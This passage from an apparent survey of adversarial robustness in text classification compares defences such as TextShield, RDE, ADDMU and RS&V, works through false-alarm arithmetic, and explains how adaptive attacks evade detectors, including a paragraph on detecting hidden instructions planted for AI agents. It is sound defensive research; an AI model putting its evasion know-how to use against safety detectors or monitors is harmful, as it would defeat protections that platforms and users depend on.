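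Their full system, ARHOCD, runs several classifiers on every version and gives each prediction its own weight. The starting weight is lower for classifiers whose predictions vary widely across versions of the same post, and for versions on which the classifiers disagree. Training alternates between the classifiers and the network that sets the weights, using adversarial sentences and separate data for each. Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack on hate speech, rumours and extremist content. The drawback is that the system must call a language model and run every classifier on every version for each post a platform receives.

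For many defenders, the choice depends mainly on whether they can retrain the classifier. Someone who sends texts to a hosted language model cannot use SEM, ASCC, IBP or adversarial training, which require retraining, or TextShield, which requires gradients. They can still use smoothing and the repair methods that need only the model's answer. The table compares the options for a defender who runs the classifier.

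| Defence | Guarantee | What needs training | Extra work per text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | The classifier | None | Weak if the adversarial sentences are made only once |
| SEM | Same label if every swap stays within a cluster | The classifier, on encoded text | A dictionary lookup | Merges words that differ in meaning |
| ASCC | None | The classifier and its embeddings | None | Depends on guessing the attacker's synonyms |
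| IBP | Proof for a stated synonym set | The classifier, slowly | None, or one pass of bounds for a proof | Large loss of benign accuracy; unusable on BERT |
| SAFER | Statistical proof for a stated synonym set | Usually the classifier | Tens of runs or more | Synonym chains blur unrelated words |
| RanMASK | Statistical proof for a number of changed words | Usually the classifier | Tens of runs or more | Hides most of the text |
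| TextShield | None | Only the detector, on known attacks | Two to three times BERT's own running time | False alarms, and no clear test against direct attack |

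## False alarms and attackers who know the defence

A detector with good published scores can still perform poorly in real use. Most tests contain as many adversarial sentences as benign ones, but a real service usually receives few attacks, so false alarms can outnumber real detections. The attackers in most tests also know nothing about the detector. Several image detectors had excellent scores until researchers designed attacks specifically to evade them, and few text detectors have faced such attacks.

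### When attacks are rare

Against TextFooler on IMDB, TextShield's detector has a recall of 98.0% and an estimated false positive rate of 4.9%. Suppose a service receives 10,000 reviews, of which 1% are attacks. The detector flags 98 of the 100 adversarial reviews and about 485 of the 9,900 benign ones, so only 98 of its 583 flags, or 17%, are right. If a is the share of attacks among all inputs, then

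precision = a × recall / (a × recall + (1 − a) × false positive rate).

| Share of attacks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of inputs are attacks, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 1% for half of its flags to be right. Researchers seldom test detectors at such a low rate. Yoo and colleagues set it at 10% in 2022, but wrote that the threshold should depend on the application and that the standard should rise as detectors improve. Four years later, *RTD-Guard* still uses 10% and calls it a low false-alarm constraint. Its detector catches 98.5% of IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler at that rate, but only 9% of its flags would be right if 1% of reviews were attacks. Yang and Li report a false positive rate of about 2% for RAPID. With its recall of 90.1% on AG News, 31% of its flags would be right at the same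 share of attacks.

One test by Yoo and colleagues comes closer to real conditions. The strict attack TF-adj fooled BERT on only about 5% of AG News items, and they kept the resulting imbalance between adversarial and benign texts. RDE's F1 fell from 95.4% to 47.4%, which implies that about 31% of the texts it flagged were adversarial.

Even a detector with low precision can save work. In the example with 10,000 reviews, a moderator would read 583 flagged reviews and find 98 of the 100 attacks. But an attacker can deliberately raise the false positive rate. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, reports that inputs built to raise false alarms cut detection accuracy by an average of about 20 to 71 points, depending on the dataset, while the classifier's predictions stayed correct. The paper also reports that a confidence check recovered much of the loss.

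### What a false alarm costs after repair

If a service rejects flagged texts, it loses a benign text with every false alarm. If it repairs them instead, a benign text often keeps its correct label. Repair helps little on IMDB, though, where TextShield lowers accuracy on benign reviews by 4.0 points and rejection would discard 4.9% of them.

Whether TextShield improves accuracy overall depends on how common attacks are. The table uses Shen and colleagues' results for BERT under TextFooler. The last column gives the share of texts that would have to be attacked for the gain on attacked texts to equal the loss on benign ones.

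| Dataset | Loss on benign texts | Gain on attacked texts | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 4.0 points | 58.5 points | 6.4% |
| Yahoo | 1.7 points | 54.5 points | 3.0% |
| AG News | 0.6 points | 44.0 points | 1.3% |

The AG News figure is rough, since 0.6 points is a difference of six items in 1,000. The loss on IMDB is clearer. If 1% of 10,000 reviews were attacks, TextShield would prevent about 59 errors and cause about 396. TextShield would therefore be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about seven times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. A fraudulent message that passes a filter may do that much harm, but one misclassified review in a survey of customer opinion probably would not.

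RS&V, which votes over randomly reworded copies of the input, barely changes accuracy on benign text. Wang and colleagues report that BERT's benign accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.1% on IMDB and fell from 94.9% to 94.6% on AG News. Every false alarm from RS&V changes the label, so some of these changes must correct mistakes BERT makes on benign text, or accuracy would fall further.

### Static and adaptive tests

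In a static test, the attacker prepares the adversarial sentences against the undefended classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image defences, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, which states what an attacker may know and do. If the defender changes the defence, testing the new version requires a new adaptive attack.

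Many tests on text fall between the two. They use direct attacks, in which an existing method such as TextFooler queries the defended system but is not redesigned to exploit the defence. The table shows which kind of test supports the main results on detection and repair.

| Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|
| Detection by WDR, RTD-Guard and TextShield | Static |
| Detection by RDE | Static and adaptive |
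| Repair by DISP | Static |
| Repair by FGWS | Static, with a later direct attack by another team |
| Detection by RS&V | Static |
| Repair by RS&V | Static and direct |
| Repair by ADFAR | Apparently direct |
| Repair by ATINTER | Direct |
| Repair by TextShield | Apparently static |

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends combining the results of different attacks, counting an input as safe only if the defence withstands all of them. A real attacker can try several attacks and keep whichever works. Shen and colleagues report four separate accuracies for TextShield with BERT on IMDB, one per attack, from 86.5% to 90.5%. If all four attacks used the same reviews, the combined accuracy could range from 54.0%, if no review was misclassified under more than one attack, to 86.5%, if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

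### Detectors for images

The best-known warning about static tests comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know a detector existed. The second knew the type of detector and how it was trained, but had no access to the trained detector. The third knew everything about the detector, including its parameters.

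Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their creators had believed. Against attacks designed for each detector, five gave no protection and three gave only a little. The other two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner also defeated the detectors without access to their parameters.

Two of the ten detectors, like TextShield's, learned from examples of attacks. On images of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of adversarial images in a static test, which is roughly the recall of TextShield's detector against TextFooler on IMDB. An attack designed to evade the detectors succeeded every time and had to change the images only about 10% to 13% more than before. On small colour photographs, the detectors did poorly even in the static test, where they flagged 40% of unaltered images when set to catch 70% of attacks.

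Researchers responded by running adaptive tests on their own defences, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences published at leading conferences, whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that researchers cannot automate adaptive attacks and have to tune each one to its target. Surviving one adaptive attack is therefore only modest evidence of robustness, and surviving a standard attack is even weaker evidence.

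### What researchers have measured on text

The newest results come from a related problem, detecting instructions that an attacker hides in text for an AI agent to read. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (August 2026) tests a detector called CAD against both static and adaptive attacks. CAD did clearly worse against adaptive attacks on both benchmarks. Far fewer adaptive attacks succeeded after adversarial training, but the agent became somewhat less useful. On one benchmark, the success rate could fall below 10% with only a small loss of usefulness.

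Training CAD on paraphrases from a language model was enough to protect it against much stronger, unseen adaptive attacks. Some competing defences, which protect the agent's whole system, withstood adaptive attacks better than CAD, but on one benchmark they were so restrictive that the agent completed few legitimate tasks. These figures do not apply to synonym swaps, but they show that a team can publish both kinds of result for a text detector.

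Most work on text classifiers has not met that standard. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey from June 2026, covers three diffusion-based defences, which add noise to a text or mask parts of it and then restore it. It found no published adaptive attack that uses diffusion against any of the three, although researchers had already built one for a similar image defence. *RTD-Guard*, from March 2026, assumes an attacker who can query the classifier but does not consider one who knows about the detector.

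In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether detectors recognise attacks or merely texts the classifier is unsure how to label. They compared ordinary adversarial sentences with ones that the classifier confidently mislabelled. The table shows recall with BERT under TextFooler attacks, at a 10% false positive rate.

| Detector | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, confident | AG News, ordinary | AG News, confident |
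|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence alone | 64.0% | 31.2% | 95.2% | 82.0% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| FGWS | 62.9% | 61.8% | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Perplexity | 31.2% | 41.9% | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 99.2% | 97.5% |

RDE and the confidence baseline lost about half their recall on SST-2, while FGWS and perplexity, which examine the wording, were not much affected. RDE missed two thirds of the attacks on the confident SST-2 sentences, but it was still much better than chance. Its F1 was 45.0%, while a detector that flagged 10% of all sentences at random would have an F1 of only 16.7%. Yin and colleagues' description of RDE's F1 as worse than random guessing is therefore misleading.

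ADDMU, the detector that Yin and colleagues propose, looks for unstable predictions, including those the classifier makes with high confidence. It masks random words in 100 copies of a text and measures how far the probability of the original label falls on average. It also runs the classifier ten times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the probabilities vary. For each measure, it calculates the share of benign texts that are at least as unstable, and it flags the text if the product of the two shares is small. ADDMU performed well in this test, but Yin and colleagues had designed the test to expose a weakness in earlier detectors. They did not report an attack designed to evade ADDMU.

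Yoo and colleagues had already tested RDE against an attacker who knew how it worked but could not see the classifier's parameters. Its AUC on IMDB fell by 2.8 to 5.7 points, a smaller drop than the loss of recall in the later tests, mostly because AUC and recall measure different things. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, RDE's recall on SST-2 halved while its AUC fell by only 5.0 points, from 86.5% to 81.5%. AUC also covers thresholds that produce more false alarms than a service could accept.

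RDE regained 0.9 to 2.5 points of AUC after Yoo and colleagues adjusted the classifier using 80 adversarial texts from ordinary attacks. They acknowledge that an attacker with full access to the model could easily evade RDE.

Wang and colleagues give the clearest comparison of repair methods. They ran five attacks on a convolutional network for AG News. In the static test, mean accuracy was 77.1% with FGWS and 86.0% with RS&V. When the same attacks could query the defended system, accuracy fell to 47.6% with FGWS but only to 84.8% with RS&V. The undefended network scored 36.8% or 38.8%, depending on which of two conflicting TextFooler figures is right. FGWS therefore lost about three quarters of its benefit, even though none of the attacks had been redesigned to defeat it.

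Shen and colleagues report no comparable test for TextShield. Its corrector, like that of FGWS, replaces words with frequent synonyms by a fixed rule, so the FGWS result gives some reason to expect a similar fall. But TextShield chooses which words to replace by saliency instead of frequency, so the loss could be smaller or larger.

### Randomness, limited access and readable text

Defenders of these methods have several replies to the image results, one being that random changes make a system harder to attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the strength of RS&V to this, and RS&V withstood all five existing attacks it was tested against. However, none of those attacks was designed for a system whose answers vary at random, so the experiment does not show whether RS&V is robust or the randomness only disrupted the attacks' search. ADFAR also uses random synonyms, and it did far worse when Gupta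 and colleagues retested it with unlimited queries.

Another reply is that real attackers seldom know a system's parameters and can make only a limited number of queries. Those constraints rule out the most powerful attacks in the image studies, but the attacks that weakened FGWS used only the system's output. Limiting queries further could help, since TextFooler already needs over 1,000 for an average IMDB review. But in one test with RoBERTa, making the attack on RDE stronger raised the average number of queries by about a quarter, from 625 to 786. A limit that stopped the stronger attack would also stop many ordinary attacks, and an attacker with several accounts might get round it.

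The most substantial reply is that a text attack has to change whole words, whereas an image attack can adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to notice. To defeat a detector, the new words must fool both the classifier and the detector while preserving the text's grammar and meaning. Yoo and colleagues found that their strongest attack evaded RDE only by making the texts visibly worse, with more grammatical errors, higher perplexity and less similarity to the originals.

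Yin and colleagues found much less damage. People rated how well the changes preserved meaning on a five-point scale, and the average for SST-2 fell only from 3.96 for ordinary attacks to 3.90 for the confident ones. The two findings are compatible, because their attacks were about as strong as the milder adaptive attack on RDE. This suggests that an attacker can weaken a detector considerably before the text gets much worse.

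Some attacks that escape detection still fail because they change the sentence's correct label. Yin and colleagues asked people to label SST-2 sentences that BAE had altered. The labellers gave the opposite of the original label to 59.7% of the sentences that ADDMU missed, but to only 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed sentence, BAE had changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen", which made the sentence truly negative. Recall therefore understates how well ADDMU finds attacks that preserve the label. The comparison used ordinary attacks, so it does not show whether attacks designed to evade a detector would change the label more often.

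A defender could make attacks harder by combining detectors that use different signals. In the adaptive tests on RDE, the AUC of both FGWS and perplexity rose while RDE's fell, so a text that evades one detector may be easier for another to catch. Combining detectors also changes how many false alarms they raise. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and two detectors each have a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 4.9%, with independent errors. If the system flags a text when either detector does, the false positive rate rises to 9.6% and only about 10% of flags are right. If it flags a text only when both do, about 80% of flags are right, but an attacker needs to evade only one of them. Requiring both would probably help less with real detectors, since the same odd but harmless text can trigger both.
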